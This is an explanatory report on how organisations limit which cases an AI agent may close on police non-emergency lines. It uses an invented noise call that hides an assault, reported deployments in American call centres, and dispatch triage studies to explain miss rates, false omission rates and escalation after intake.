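# Limiting which cases an AI agent may handle when a minor case can turn serious

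## Why the stakes of a delegated case may be unknown at the start

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over several steps, such as asking questions, looking things up, filling in forms and sending messages. Organisations tend to give agents routine cases first, such as refund requests, changed appointments and complaints to a city about a barking dog. These cases are numerous, and a mistake in one usually does little harm. But someone has to decide that a case is routine before anyone has dealt with it, when little is known about it. Some cases that look minor are already serious, and others become serious while the agent is working on them. Organisations therefore have to limit which cases an agent may take, and they have to base those limits on first impressions.

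Many police services publish a non-emergency number, alongside 911 or 999, for matters that can wait, and some American call centres now let an AI agent answer it. Suppose a man in a block of flats calls such a number just after eleven at night. A man upstairs is beating his partner, but the caller reports only that the neighbours are banging furniture and shouting again, and that he has work in the morning. The agent asks for the address and whether the noise is still going on. It then records a noise complaint, gives him the number of the city office that deals with noise, and ends the call.

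The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and is responsible for what it does, which in this example is the police service rather than the company that sold the software. The police service has set a delegated scope, meaning the cases the agent may handle and the actions it may take on them without asking a person. The scope includes noise complaints but not assaults. This limit helps only if the agent can tell the two apart at intake, the first contact, when a case is described, classified and assigned. Intake here took perhaps ninety seconds, and the result depended on the word "noise".

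If the agent had recognised the danger, it should have escalated the case by moving it to a person or service with more authority or skill. Escalation involves a handoff, in which the case passes from one handler to another along with its information and the responsibility for it. If a dispatcher gets the caller on the line but not the address or the detail about shouting, the handoff is incomplete. The agent instead chose closure, which means it ended the case without passing it to a person, and from then on nobody was checking on the flat upstairs.

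For *City testing new AI dispatch system to handle non-emergency calls* (2026), a Salem Reporter journalist called the police non-emergency number in Salem, Oregon, with a noise complaint to test the system. The AI assistant asked a series of questions, then gave out phone numbers for the city's community development and code enforcement staff. Closing a noise complaint this way is ordinary practice, and it is sensible if the problem is a loud party. The city told the paper that the system sends emergencies to a human operator, but a test with an ordinary complaint cannot show how well the system recognizes an emergency.

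### Misread cases and changed cases

In the invented call, it is unclear when the assault began. If it was already under way when the neighbour rang, the case was serious from the start, the shouting was evidence of it, and the agent misread the call. But two people may really have been moving furniture at eleven and arguing about it, with the violence starting twenty minutes later. In that case, the agent classified the call correctly and the case changed afterwards. The deployer's records might be identical either way, showing a noise complaint closed at 11:04 pm and an ambulance at the same address before midnight.

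The remedy depends on why the agent missed the danger. If the call contained a sign of danger and the agent overlooked it, the deployer needs an agent that recognises such signs. If one more question, such as "What are they shouting?", would have revealed the danger, the deployer needs a better list of questions. If the caller did not know about the danger, better intake would not have helped, and the deployer can only consider whether the agent should handle complaints of that kind at all.

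Better judgement at intake does not help when a case is minor at first and becomes serious later, because an agent that judged it perfectly at intake would still close it. A second look helps with these cases. It could be a return call, a search for other reports from the same address, a limit on how long a case may stay open, or a quick way for the person who reported the problem to say that it has got worse. A second look is less useful when the agent misread the case at intake. Without new information, the same model rereads the same words and will often reach the same answer.

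A deployer that counts only "minor cases that turned out serious" cannot tell whether to spend money on intake or on follow-up. To find out, somebody has to listen to the recording and establish when the harm began, but the time the harm began cannot always be established.

In Milwaukee, human call-takers misread an emergency and did not correct the mistake despite several chances. Early on Monday 27 July 2026, a man attacked a 99-year-old woman in her home. The alert service Life Alert put the first call through to the city's 911 centre at 5:15 a.m., and two more calls followed. In one of them, according to FOX10's *99-year-old attacked in home waited 3 hours for police* (2026), the woman can be heard screaming for help while a man yells threats. Jannene (2026), in *911 Officials Pledge Transparency, Then Walk Out*, reported that two call-takers failed to trigger an immediate response even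 as the evidence grew more explicit. They had entered the attack as a "Priority 3" welfare check, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee 911 delay*, and help came only about two and a half hours later, after the woman had called 911 herself.

The wrong label explains only part of that delay. Police are supposed to answer a Priority 3 check within fifteen minutes, and FOX6 News could not establish why the dispatchers, who receive cases from the call-takers, sent nobody in that time. Better classification would have corrected the label, but there was also a failure to notice that the case had been open for longer than its category allowed. A check on elapsed time would have caught this under any label.

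### Under-triage and over-triage

In medicine, triage means sorting patients by urgency, and dispatchers use the word for sorting calls. Anyone sorting cases into "minor" and "serious" can under-triage, by treating a serious case as minor, or over-triage, by treating a minor case as serious. A case is serious here if a wrong or late response could cause grave harm, whether or not that is apparent at intake.

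| | The case is minor | The case is serious |
|---|---|---|
| **The handler treats it as minor** | Correct: a loud party gets a complaint number | Under-triage: an assault gets a complaint number |
| **The handler treats it as serious** | Over-triage: a loud party gets a patrol car at once | Correct: an assault gets a patrol car at once |

The definition of under-triage depends on the possible harm, not on what the handler could have known, so even a conscientious call-taker will under-triage a dangerous call if nobody could have detected the danger from it. Whether the handler could have known matters when a deployer assigns blame, but it does not reduce the harm to the person in danger, and the deployer should disregard it when estimating its risk.

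The table also describes a case at a single moment, and a case can move from one box to another. If the violence began at 11:20, the neighbour's complaint belonged in the top left box at 11:00 and in the top right box twenty minutes later, although nobody had made a new decision in between. An auditor who judges every intake decision by how the case ended will count all such cases as intake errors, and the deployer may then spend years improving a part of the process that was working.

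Over-triaging a single call is usually harmless, but over-triaging thousands takes up the staff needed for serious cases. StateScoop's *Utah to deploy AI to handle non-emergency calls, speed up 911 response* reports that non-emergency calls, including noise complaints, make up an estimated 65% of the workload at Utah's call centres, enough to delay the response to real emergencies. An agent that passed every one of those calls to a person would never under-triage, but it would not reduce the staff's workload. The deployer has to accept some errors of both kinds, and since a missed assault is far worse than a wasted patrol, it will normally want over-triage to be much more common than under-triage.

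### How far emergency dispatch is a guide

Like deployers of AI agents, ambulance dispatchers and police call-takers must sort cases on very little information. They have done so for decades, and researchers have measured how often they miss serious cases. *Issue 41 Case1*, a case report from the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, describes a British 999 call that consisted of key presses and a cough. The call-taker had asked the caller to cough if she needed the police. She coughed, and the line went dead before she could give any details. Two minutes after the call began, the call-taker passed the incident to dispatch with the harm entered as "unknown reason for call". This was a sound decision on almost no evidence, because the entry recorded the uncertainty instead of a guess.

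Dispatchers must also choose between a limited response, such as a telephone report, and a fuller one, such as a patrol car, which is always scarce. They sometimes learn how the case turned out, because an officer arrives at the scene or a hospital makes a diagnosis. Outcomes are easiest to learn for calls that got the fuller response. If the caller was only given a telephone number, the outcome may go unrecorded unless someone calls again. Even so, many organisations that deploy agents have no outcome data at all, and the dispatch studies are the closest thing they have to a measured record.

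The comparison is weaker where errors repeat. When a human call-taker misses a veiled plea for help, a colleague might have caught it, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same calls in the same way. Suppose call-takers each miss one serious call in twenty, independently of one another. If a victim rings twice and reaches two different people, the chance that both miss the danger is one in 400. Now suppose an agent also misses one serious call in twenty, but always the same sort, such as calls from people with a particular accent or people pretending to order a pizza. Its average miss rate is the same, but those callers gain nothing by ringing again and are left with no protection.

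Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Language models vary a little from one run to the next, and people share errors too. In Milwaukee, two call-takers made errors on the same attack, which would be unlikely if each had judged it independently. The centres in Salem, Snohomish County in Washington State and Dane County in Wisconsin all use a call assistant from Aurelian, so a flaw in the underlying model could appear in all three at once, though each centre configures the system for itself. One advantage of a repeated error is that a deployer who finds it can correct it everywhere, provided they can trace it. Snohomish County's emergency call centre, SNO911 (2024), told police and fire crews that the dispatch record would clearly mark every incident the AI had taken, and asked them to report anything unexpected.

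Agents can also do more than talk to callers. Dane County (2026) announced that its assistant would gather the information needed to create a request for service, so its work ends in a record that other people act on. A misleading remark does its harm during the call, when the caller can object. But a dispatcher who later reads "noise complaint" on a screen never heard the shouting and has no particular reason to doubt the label. Agents in other trades may also issue refunds, cancel bookings or lock accounts, so a wrong classification can do harm before any person has seen the case.

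An agent that works from a transcript of the caller's words may also have no record of sounds that a human call-taker would hear, such as a crash in the background that the caller doesn't mention. Results from human listeners could therefore make the agent's task look easier than it is.

### Agents on non-emergency lines in late 2026

Call centres are already making these choices. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* on 3 December that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure is loose because it combines centres that are only considering a tool with centres that rely on one, and it covers every kind of AI, including software that only transcribes calls. The 740 respondents were individual professionals, so several may have described the same centre. They named non-emergency calls, transcription and translation as suitable first uses.

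Some centres already use AI to take calls. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker named AVA has handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, which linked the move to a critical staff shortage. That figure measures workload, not how many callers had a serious problem or what happened to them. New Orleans uses AI on 911 itself, but only to screen calls about crashes the centre already knows of, according to OPCD's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026).

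The centre that serves Salt Lake County, Utah, scheduled the launch of its own agent for 4 December 2026, which is too recent for any results. The centre receives about 850,000 calls a year, about 600,000 of them non-emergency, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. Officials there say that about 70% of the non-emergency calls are routine questions, such as office hours or how to file a police report. These are close to ideal for an agent, because they rarely come from someone in danger. The other 30% comes to about 180,000 calls a year, or nearly 500 a day, and would include complaints like the neighbour's.

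The centre's director, Ivan Whitaker, told KSL that the agent is "set very sensitive" and will pass any emergency to a live dispatcher, so the centre has in effect chosen to accept over-triage. He also stressed that anyone who dials 911 will still reach a trained person. That protects callers who know they have an emergency and choose the right number, but not the man in the block of flats, who rang the non-emergency line because, as far as he knew, he was calling about noise. Trained staff also misjudge calls, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department acknowledges in its manual that its staff have transferred 911 calls to a station's business line when they should have handled them as emergencies.

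## Estimating how many serious cases are missed at intake

A deployer that wants to estimate how many serious cases its agent will treat as minor can start with published figures from ambulance services, whose crews visit most callers, including many who can wait, and record how ill each patient turned out to be. But these figures vary widely, partly because researchers use "under-triage" for more than one calculation.

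### How call-takers sort calls

Some ambulance services give their call-takers a script to read aloud, and the caller's answers determine a code. According to *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (Levy, Crowe and colleagues, 2024), more than 3,500 centres in 46 countries use the best-known script, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), and its sister system for fire calls. An MPDS code combines a number for the complaint with a word for the urgency. The six urgency levels run from OMEGA, for callers who may not need an ambulance, through ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE and DELTA to ECHO, for callers who need one immediately.

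Each service decides what to send for each code, so two services with the same script can respond differently to the same call. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) studied the capital region of Quebec, which uses the MPDS codes but ranks them by its own priorities.

Other services, mostly in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe, use criteria-based systems, which list the signs of each level of urgency but leave the questioning to the call-taker. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2014) describes the Danish version, which has 37 groups of complaints. Each group has five levels, from A for a threat to life down to E, for which no ambulance is sent. The system relies on the judgement of the nurses, paramedics and doctors who apply it.

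Call-takers using a script ask every caller the same questions. One call-taker interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* found cardiac arrests the easiest calls because "you follow it, word for word". A freer conversation makes it easier to follow up an odd remark, but critics cited in *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a Norwegian study, object that it is hard to check whether the call-taker kept to the guideline. The deployer of an AI agent faces the same choice between a script that is easy to check and questions that adapt to the caller.

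Nobody has settled which approach is more accurate, and even a careful comparison can mislead. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 53 Swedish call-takers handled calls from people trained to play patients, using the country's existing protocol for half of the calls and a prototype for the rest. They recognised 83% of the calls that experts had placed at the top level beforehand when using the existing protocol, and 54% when using the prototype. But the existing protocol had three levels and the prototype four, and when the researchers merged the prototype's top two levels, its figure rose to 79%. The call-takers also knew the existing protocol from their daily work, while their only preparation for the prototype was some reading and a half-hour meeting.

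### How researchers decide which calls were serious

To count the serious cases missed at intake, researchers need a reference standard, meaning a later judgement they treat as correct. They usually use the hospital's diagnosis for strokes, but more often use the ambulance crew's assessment on arrival for urgency in general. Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015) preferred the crew's assessment in their Swiss study, *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, because time and treatment can change a patient's condition before a hospital doctor sees them.

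Researchers also disagree about what counts as serious. Nicoletta's team in Quebec counted a case as urgent if the paramedics judged that the patient had to reach hospital without delay, using provincial criteria such as low blood pressure. Levy and colleagues counted cases in which the patient had received a treatment or hospital diagnosis that medical directors had voted "time-critical". In Denmark, Andersen and colleagues looked for callers who died on the day of the call. Most patients who need a fast ambulance survive the day, so counting deaths will find far fewer missed calls than counting urgent patients.

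Even a crew that arrives within ten minutes cannot observe the patient's condition during the call. Nicoletta and colleagues point out that a long wait can make a case more urgent even if the call-taker ranked it correctly. Figures for under-triage therefore include some cases that became more urgent only after intake.

The organisation that maintains MPDS objects to judging call-takers by outcomes at all. In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, its staff (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) replied to the Quebec study that a code expresses the risk at the time of the call. They argue that a patient over 35 with chest pain needs a timely assessment from a skilled crew, even if the crew then finds nothing dangerous. They have an interest in the matter, but they are right that a harmless outcome does not prove that the call carried no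 risk. This weakens the figures for over-triage more than those for under-triage, because a gravely ill patient in a low-priority case did need a faster response.

### Wide ranges and weak evidence

*The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviewed 18 studies of how accurately call-takers sort calls. The main measure is sensitivity, the share of serious cases that call-takers recognise; the rest are missed. Sensitivity for cardiac arrest ranged from 66% to 86% in ordinary use, and was 73% and 93% in two Japanese services that had revised their protocols. For stroke it ranged from 53% to 86%, so call-takers missed about one stroke in seven in some places and nearly half in others.

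Stroke is hard to recognise by telephone because callers often describe something else. In one reviewed study, more than one in ten stroke patients were recorded as a "sick person", and about as many were recorded as a fall. The script with the best sensitivity for stroke recognised most strokes partly because it also flagged nearly three out of four patients who were not having one, a specificity of only 27%.

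The reviewers rated the evidence on dispatch accuracy low or very low overall under GRADE, a standard scheme for rating medical evidence. Nearly all the researchers had worked backwards from existing records, and their definitions differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results. The rating means that the reported rates are uncertain, and the true ones could be better or worse. A deployer can reasonably conclude from the review that trained people with established protocols miss a substantial share of serious calls, but cannot apply any single figure from it to an agent.

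### A year of ambulance calls in the Western Cape

Binks (2025) compared call-takers' rankings with crews' findings for 242,576 ambulance responses in the Western Cape, South Africa, between October 2018 and September 2019. The call-takers used a flexible system, similar to a criteria-based one, with only two priorities. On arrival, the crews gave each living patient a colour. The study counted red and orange as urgent, and yellow and green as not urgent.

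The study reports over-triage of 62.28%, under-triage of 15.29%, sensitivity of 53.71% and specificity of 74.31%. The table below restates the results per 1,000 calls because these percentages don't clearly show how many people the call-takers missed.

| | Urgent on arrival | Not urgent on arrival | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranked high by the call-taker** | 121 | 199 | 320 |
| **Ranked low by the call-taker** | 104 | 576 | 680 |
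| **All calls** | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Of every 1,000 calls, about 225 involved an urgent patient. The call-takers recognised 121 of these and ranked the other 104 low, a miss rate of about 46%. They also correctly ranked 576 non-urgent calls low, so they ranked 68% of all calls low. Doing that at random would have missed 68% of the urgent patients, so the call-takers did better than chance. The miss rate was similar two years earlier, when Alshehri, Pigoga and Wallis (2020) studied the same service in *Dispatcher Triage Accuracy in the Western Cape Government Emergency Medical Services System*. They found a sensitivity of 49%, which means that the call-takers missed about half of the urgent patients.

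These patients still got an ambulance, but with less urgency. The colours the crews assigned could also be wrong, and nobody checked them against hospital findings. Some of the 104 patients may have been less ill when they called than when the crews assessed them.

### Two calculations called under-triage

The 46% and the published 15% describe the same 104 patients. The two calculations divide them by different totals:

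- Miss rate = missed ÷ all urgent patients = 104 ÷ 225 = 46%
- False omission rate = missed ÷ all calls ranked low = 104 ÷ 680 = 15%

Binks reports both figures, calling the 15% "undertriage" and the 46% "modified undertriage". The first usage comes from the Cribari matrix, a standard table in hospital trauma care. Critics object that patients with minor injuries were never at risk of undertriage, so including them in the total makes the result look better than it is.

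The choice of denominator can decide whether a service appears to meet a standard. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria* evaluates the rules Swedish hospitals use to call out a full trauma team. Under the older rules, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team. By the Cribari matrix, that was 4.8% of 1,037 patients, just inside the 5% limit that the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee considers acceptable. But only 93 patients were severely injured, so the hospitals failed to call the full team for 54% of them.

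Reviews and even single papers mix the miss rate with the false omission rate. Bohm and Kurland list under-triage of 4.6% for the Swiss service and 19.7% for one method of sending London's air ambulance, but the Swiss figure is a false omission rate and the London figure is a miss rate. The Swiss service's miss rate was 14%, so the gap is much smaller than it looks. Nicoletta and colleagues define under-triage as the miss rate, but the 7.2% they report for the standard MPDS priorities is the false omission rate. The miss rate was 10%. Torlén and colleagues divide missed cases by all calls, serious or not, which would give the Western Cape a third figure of 10%.

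Over-triage rates also depend on the denominator. The Western Cape's 62% is the share of high-ranked calls that were not urgent. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* instead defines over-triage as the share of non-urgent patients who received a high rank. By that definition, the Western Cape's rate was 26%.

A deployer needs both the miss rate and the false omission rate. The miss rate is the chance that the agent will fail to recognise a caller in danger. The false omission rate is the chance that a case the agent has treated as minor is serious. The deployer can multiply the false omission rate by the number of cases treated as minor to estimate how many of them are serious.

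The false omission rate also depends heavily on how common serious cases are. If *p* is the share of all cases that are serious, *m* the miss rate and *s* the specificity, then:

False omission rate = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

If only 1% of the Western Cape's calls were urgent and its call-takers had the same miss rate and specificity, the false omission rate would fall from 15% to 0.6%. An urgent patient would still be no more likely to get a high rank.

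For the same reason, a deployer can lower an agent's false omission rate just by giving it more harmless calls. The centre that serves Salt Lake County receives about 420,000 routine questions a year on its non-emergency line and 180,000 other calls. Suppose 1% of those other calls are serious and the agent treats half of the serious ones as minor. Its false omission rate among the 180,000 calls is then about 0.5%. Counting the routine questions as well lowers the rate to 0.15%, but the agent has still failed the same 900 callers and its miss rate is still 50%.

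A supplier may therefore quote an accurate error rate that is of little use to the deployer. Suppose an agent treated 10,000 calls as minor and 100 of them were serious. The supplier can advertise an error rate of 1%, but the agent missed 5% of serious calls if it recognised and passed on another 1,900, and half of them if it recognised only another 100. The deployer should ask for the four counts behind any percentage, as shown in the table above, and for the definition of "serious" used to produce them.

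Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, can be even less informative. *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints* (Binks, Wallis and Stassen, 2026) reports 90.4% accuracy on the test cases for a decision tree built from the Western Cape's records. Low-urgency cases made up 90.4% of that sample, so a rule that labelled every patient low-urgency would have scored the same. The tree identified 107 of the 522 more urgent patients, so its miss rate was about 80%. But its false omission rate was only 8%, about half that of the call-takers across all complaints.

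Binks and colleagues' counts show that the tree identified a fifth of the more urgent cases. They interpret the 50% specificity, also given in the abstract, as meaning that it identified half, but that figure is the share of the tree's urgent labels that were correct. They recommend further testing before any service uses the tree.

### Low-priority calls that proved safe

Other researchers have found very few serious cases among low-priority calls. In 2015, the Los Angeles Fire Department began sending a basic ambulance crew, without paramedics, to most people with abdominal pain. Abramson, Sanko and colleagues examined 33,267 such calls over three years and found seven patients who needed resuscitation, a defibrillator or help with their airway. That is 0.021% of the calls, compared with 0.82% of all the department's emergency calls. In two of the seven cases, the caller had described abnormal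 breathing and, under the protocol, the call-taker should have sent paramedics.

The result supports sending a less skilled crew quickly, but it doesn't show that a call can safely be closed without sending anyone. Abramson and colleagues included only patients over 15 whom the caller had described as awake and breathing normally, so the call-takers had already asked about the most dangerous signs. The researchers had no hospital outcomes, so they would not have counted a patient who needed emergency surgery that night. Another 240 patients had very low blood pressure when the crew arrived. The basic crews still drove with lights and sirens, and took eight minutes on average.

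Levy and colleagues examined 1,715,612 emergency responses by eight American ambulance services to find which callers could wait. They sorted the responses by complaint and MPDS level. They called a combination safe to hold in a queue if fewer than 1% of its patients needed time-critical treatment from the crew and fewer than 5% had a time-critical outcome in hospital, and unsafe if either share was above 10%. Of the 162 combinations with enough calls to judge, 30 were safe, 72 were unsafe, and 60 fell in between. The safe combinations covered only 8% of all responses.

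The MPDS levels worked as intended on average. About 1% of OMEGA patients needed time-critical treatment from the crew, compared with 38% of ECHO patients. But some complaints were more or less serious than their level implied. At the two lowest levels, ten combinations of complaint and level were unsafe to hold, including several for transfers between medical facilities. Among patients with known hospital outcomes in ALPHA-level calls about allergic reactions and stings, 37% had a time-critical outcome. Abdominal pain counted as safe to hold even at the CHARLIE level.

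That finding on abdominal pain may be a little too favourable. The paper reports that 1.2% of CHARLIE-level abdominal pain patients with a known outcome had a time-critical hospital outcome, but that figure is 232 out of 19,912, a total that includes every response. Across the study, the researchers knew the outcome for only about 44% of the patients taken to hospital. If that held for abdominal pain, the true share would be nearer 3%, still below the 5% limit. For the much smaller group of BRAVO-level abdominal pain calls, it would be about 6%, above the limit. A deployer with few outcome records could easily make a category look safer than it is in the same way, by counting unknown outcomes as good ones.

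Medical directors set the limits by consensus when deciding which patients could wait for an ambulance that would still come. A deployer should be cautious about using the same limits to decide which calls an agent may close. If an agent closed 500 calls a day and 1% were serious, it would close five serious cases a day.

The Danish researchers studied same-day deaths among 94,488 emergency callers whom the call-takers had placed below the top level. They found 192 and had enough information to review 152 of them. Three independent specialists read the records and listened to the calls. They judged that a different response might have prevented 18 of the deaths, or one for every 5,249 callers, but they could not say with confidence that it would have prevented any of them.

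Andersen and colleagues also found that in five of the 18 cases the caller had given too little warning, and the call-taker had responded reasonably to what the caller said. In the other 13, the call-taker had not used the protocol or had used it wrongly. One man found his 77-year-old mother on the floor and told the call-taker that she might have a broken arm. He also said twice that she was having severe difficulty breathing. The call-taker recorded a possible fracture, and she was in cardiac arrest by the time the ambulance arrived. As with "noise" in the invented police call, the call-taker labelled the case by the injury and did not change the label when the caller mentioned something worse.

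### Why the results differ

The studies' results are closer to each other than their headline figures make them seem. The table below compares three of the studies on the same basis, with the Quebec and American miss rates calculated from the published counts.

| Service | What counted as serious | Share of all cases that were serious | False omission rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Cape (Binks) | The crew coded the patient red or orange | 22% | 15% | 46% |
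| Quebec's capital region, local priorities (Nicoletta and colleagues) | The crew judged that the patient had to reach hospital without delay | 20% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Eight American services, two lowest MPDS levels (Levy and colleagues) | The crew gave time-critical treatment | 6.4% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| The same American services | The patient had a time-critical outcome in hospital | 12% | about 5.7% | 12% |

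The two American rows show the effect of the reference standard. They cover the same services and call-takers, but when serious cases are identified by hospital outcome instead of by the crew's treatment, the miss rate is twice as high and the false omission rate is about four times as high. The false omission rate rises partly because more cases are serious by the hospital standard. Nearly twice as many patients had a time-critical hospital outcome as received time-critical treatment from the crew.

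Serious cases are about equally common in the Western Cape and Quebec, so their frequency cannot explain the gap in miss rates. The main reason is probably that Quebec's call-takers ranked 79% of calls urgent, while the Western Cape's ranked only 32% urgent. Quebec misses few urgent patients because it treats most callers as urgent, which takes up a lot of ambulance time. Nearly half of its urgent calls are in a middle priority that lets crews choose whether to use lights and sirens. If those calls counted as low-priority, Quebec's miss rate would rise from 5.6% to 32%. A deployer can therefore learn little from a system's miss rate without also knowing how many cases the system treats as serious.

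The type of complaint matters as much, and abdominal pain shows all these effects. In Los Angeles, 0.021% of abdominal pain calls involved an immediate threat to life. In the Western Cape, crews found 9.7% of low-ranked abdominal pain patients to be urgent, a rate more than 400 times as high. The two figures can both be right, because a red or orange code is a much wider category than a need for resuscitation, and the Los Angeles figure excludes everyone who was not awake and breathing normally.

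Within the Western Cape, chest pain had a higher false omission rate than abdominal pain but a much lower miss rate. Of the chest pain patients ranked low, 29% were urgent (the false omission rate), three times the share for abdominal pain. But the call-takers ranked so few chest pain calls low that they missed only 6% of the urgent ones. They ranked almost every abdominal pain call low and missed 97% of the urgent ones. A deployer that looked only at the false omission rate would worry about chest pain, even though the call-takers recognised nearly all the urgent cases.

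Vague complaints deserve extra scrutiny. In the Western Cape, 28% of the urgent patients whom call-takers ranked low were in one category, pain not related to the heart. In Denmark, 66 of the 152 deaths were labelled "unclear problem", the most common label.

Of these ambulance categories, assault is the closest to the work of a police line. Western Cape call-takers gave low priority to 2,328 (42%) of the 5,580 assault patients who needed urgent care, even though they knew the calls were about assaults. An agent that hears only about banging furniture has less information, and none of these studies measures how often such a call involves an assault.

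## Estimating how many cases prove serious after intake

Dispatch records rarely show when a case became serious, so a deployer has to estimate indirectly how often this happens after intake. Researchers have compared the labels police calls received at intake with their final labels, counted how often unarmed teams ask the police for help, and studied what happens when a nurse or paramedic questions low-priority ambulance callers a second time. All three approaches involve counting calls that somebody relabelled or escalated after intake, which include cases misread at intake as well as cases that changed later.

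### Labels that change by the end of a call

In Chandler, Arizona, a police call-taker assigns each call a type, such as "theft" or "disturbance", and the officer who handles the call assigns a type again when closing it. Simpson and Orosco (2021), in *Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service*, compared the initial and final types of 515,155 telephone calls between 2013 and 2019. They sorted 109 call types into 30 categories and found that about 85% of calls ended in the category they started in. This share varied widely between categories.

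| Category at intake | Calls | Share that ended in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 50,733 | 99% |
| Disturbance | 44,975 | 85% |
| Wellness check | 26,463 | 83% |
| Mental health | 9,310 | 65% |
| Domestic disturbance | 31,473 | 58% |
| Assault | 6,903 | 51% |
| Unknown trouble | 8,514 | 0% |

Only some of the 15% of calls that changed category became more serious. When officers changed a mental health label, they usually replaced it with a wellness check, a request for general help or a call to assist the fire service. About half of the calls that began as assaults ended as something else, and few of those changes could have been upgrades because assault is already a serious category. In an older study of Boston that Simpson and Orosco cite, the calls that seemed most serious at first were the most likely to be downgraded.

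Many of the changes may not reflect anything an officer learned at the scene. When Simpson and Orosco excluded calls that officers had closed without formal contact with anyone, 94% of the remaining calls kept their category. The remaining calls can therefore account for at most 6 of the 15 percentage points, so more than half of the changes came from calls closed without formal contact.

Simpson and Orosco, who have both worked as police dispatchers, describe how a report of a suspicious person outside a house could become a breach of a protection order and then a domestic disturbance. The same labels would appear if the caller had mentioned an ex-husband at the start and the call-taker had ignored it. They call every change a misclassification, but acknowledge that different labels can be accurate at different times. They could not separate errors from real changes in their data. A deployer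 can avoid part of this problem by recording when each label changed and what new information led to the change.

They did not report how many calls became more serious, but their totals allow a rough ceiling for one kind of change. About 18,000 calls began and ended as domestic disturbances. Officers closed about 4% of all calls under that label, or at most about 23,000 after allowing for rounding. So at most about 5,000 calls, roughly 1% of those that started under another label, can have ended as domestic disturbances. But the neighbour's call about banging furniture would probably have started as a "disturbance", and if all 5,000 came from that category, they would make up 11% of it. The true share of "disturbance" calls that ended as domestic disturbances could be anywhere from zero to 11%, and it would still omit violence that officers recorded as assault or never recorded.

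The records also omit the many calls that call-takers settle by telephone without creating a formal record, so Simpson and Orosco could not check whether any of those callers had reported a crime that the call-taker failed to recognise. These calls matter most to a deployer because an agent settles a call in the same way when it gives the caller the noise office's number.

Even when an officer attends, the final label is not an independent check on the first. Gillooly showed this in *"Lights and Sirens"* (2021), a study of 31 call-takers at a dispatch centre in southeast Michigan, which the Council on Criminal Justice has summarised. From more than 20,000 calls, Gillooly selected those about mental health and non-domestic assaults. Some call-takers, termed "alarmist" in the study, ranked the same type of call as high priority more often than their colleagues. Worse calls did not explain the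 difference, since neither the caller's problem nor the season or neighbourhood predicted how alarmist the call-taker was.

Officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to record a call as high priority if the call-taker had done so. They were six times as likely to rank a mental health call as high priority if an alarmist call-taker had handled it rather than a calmer one, and twice as likely for an assault call. The officers may have seen what they expected to see, or expecting danger may have made some encounters tenser. If a low ranking influences officers in the same way, the rate at which their rankings match the call-takers' will overstate how often the call-takers were right.

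Gillooly could detect this effect only because the call-takers differed. If a single agent answers every call, the deployer has no other call-taker to compare it with, and officers may come to share its bias without anyone noticing.

### How often civilian teams call the police

*How unarmed 911 teams are reshaping public safety in nearly 100 cities* (Anderson, 2026) reports that nearly 100 American cities send unarmed teams instead of police to some 911 calls. A team asks for police backup when it finds more danger than it can handle. The escalation rate is the share of cases begun at the lower level that somebody escalates, which here is the share of the teams' calls on which they ask for backup.

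The best-known programme, Crisis Assistance Helping Out on the Streets (CAHOOTS), began in Eugene, Oregon, in 1989 and sent out a medic and a crisis worker in a van. According to the Eugene Police Department's *CAHOOTS Program Analysis* (2021), CAHOOTS teams asked for police backup 311 times in 2019, or on about 2% of the roughly 14,200 calls they attended without other services at first. The analysts counted a call only if dispatchers had sent CAHOOTS alone and officers had arrived later. In at least 25 cases, or about one call in 570, the police treated the request as an emergency and came with lights and sirens.

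Other publications give lower rates for the same year. The Vera Institute of Justice compared the same 311 requests with an estimated 24,000 calls, or 1.3%. HMP Global Learning Network's *So far so safe* reports 150 requests from roughly 24,000 calls, or 0.6%. The 24,000 total cannot consist only of calls that CAHOOTS handled alone in Eugene, because the police found 20,746 calls from the public with any link to CAHOOTS, including many that no team reached.

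The rate varied much more between types of call. Teams asked for backup on about 1% of calls to assist the public, 4% of welfare checks and 5% of calls about suicidal people. On criminal trespass calls, which dispatchers traditionally give to the police, they asked for it on 23 of 69 (33%). Suppose a team attends 1,000 welfare checks a year and needs backup on 40. If dispatchers replaced 200 of the welfare checks with trespass calls, the team would need backup about 99 times. Its rate would rise from 4% to 10%, even though neither the team nor the city had become less safe.

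Eugene's dispatchers kept most calls that sounded dangerous away from CAHOOTS. The City of Eugene's *Official Eugene communications protocol for CAHOOTS* required them to refer any request that involved a crime, a potentially hostile person or a dangerous situation to the police or the fire and ambulance service. *Mobile Crisis Response Teams Support Better Policing* (Davis, Norris and colleagues, 2025) found that dispatchers did not send CAHOOTS alone to robberies, fights or armed people. Dispatchers could also send the police and CAHOOTS together from the start, and those calls never counted as backup requests. In 2019 the police and CAHOOTS both attended about 1,700 calls besides the 311 backup requests.

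A deployer that counts only calls for police backup would also miss patients who turn out to need an ambulance. Davis and colleagues studied 911 calls in Eugene and neighbouring Springfield from 2014 to 2021, and found that fire or ambulance crews responded to 4.3% of those that CAHOOTS attended without the police. Dispatchers may have sent some of these crews at the outset, so the rate of escalation after intake may be lower.

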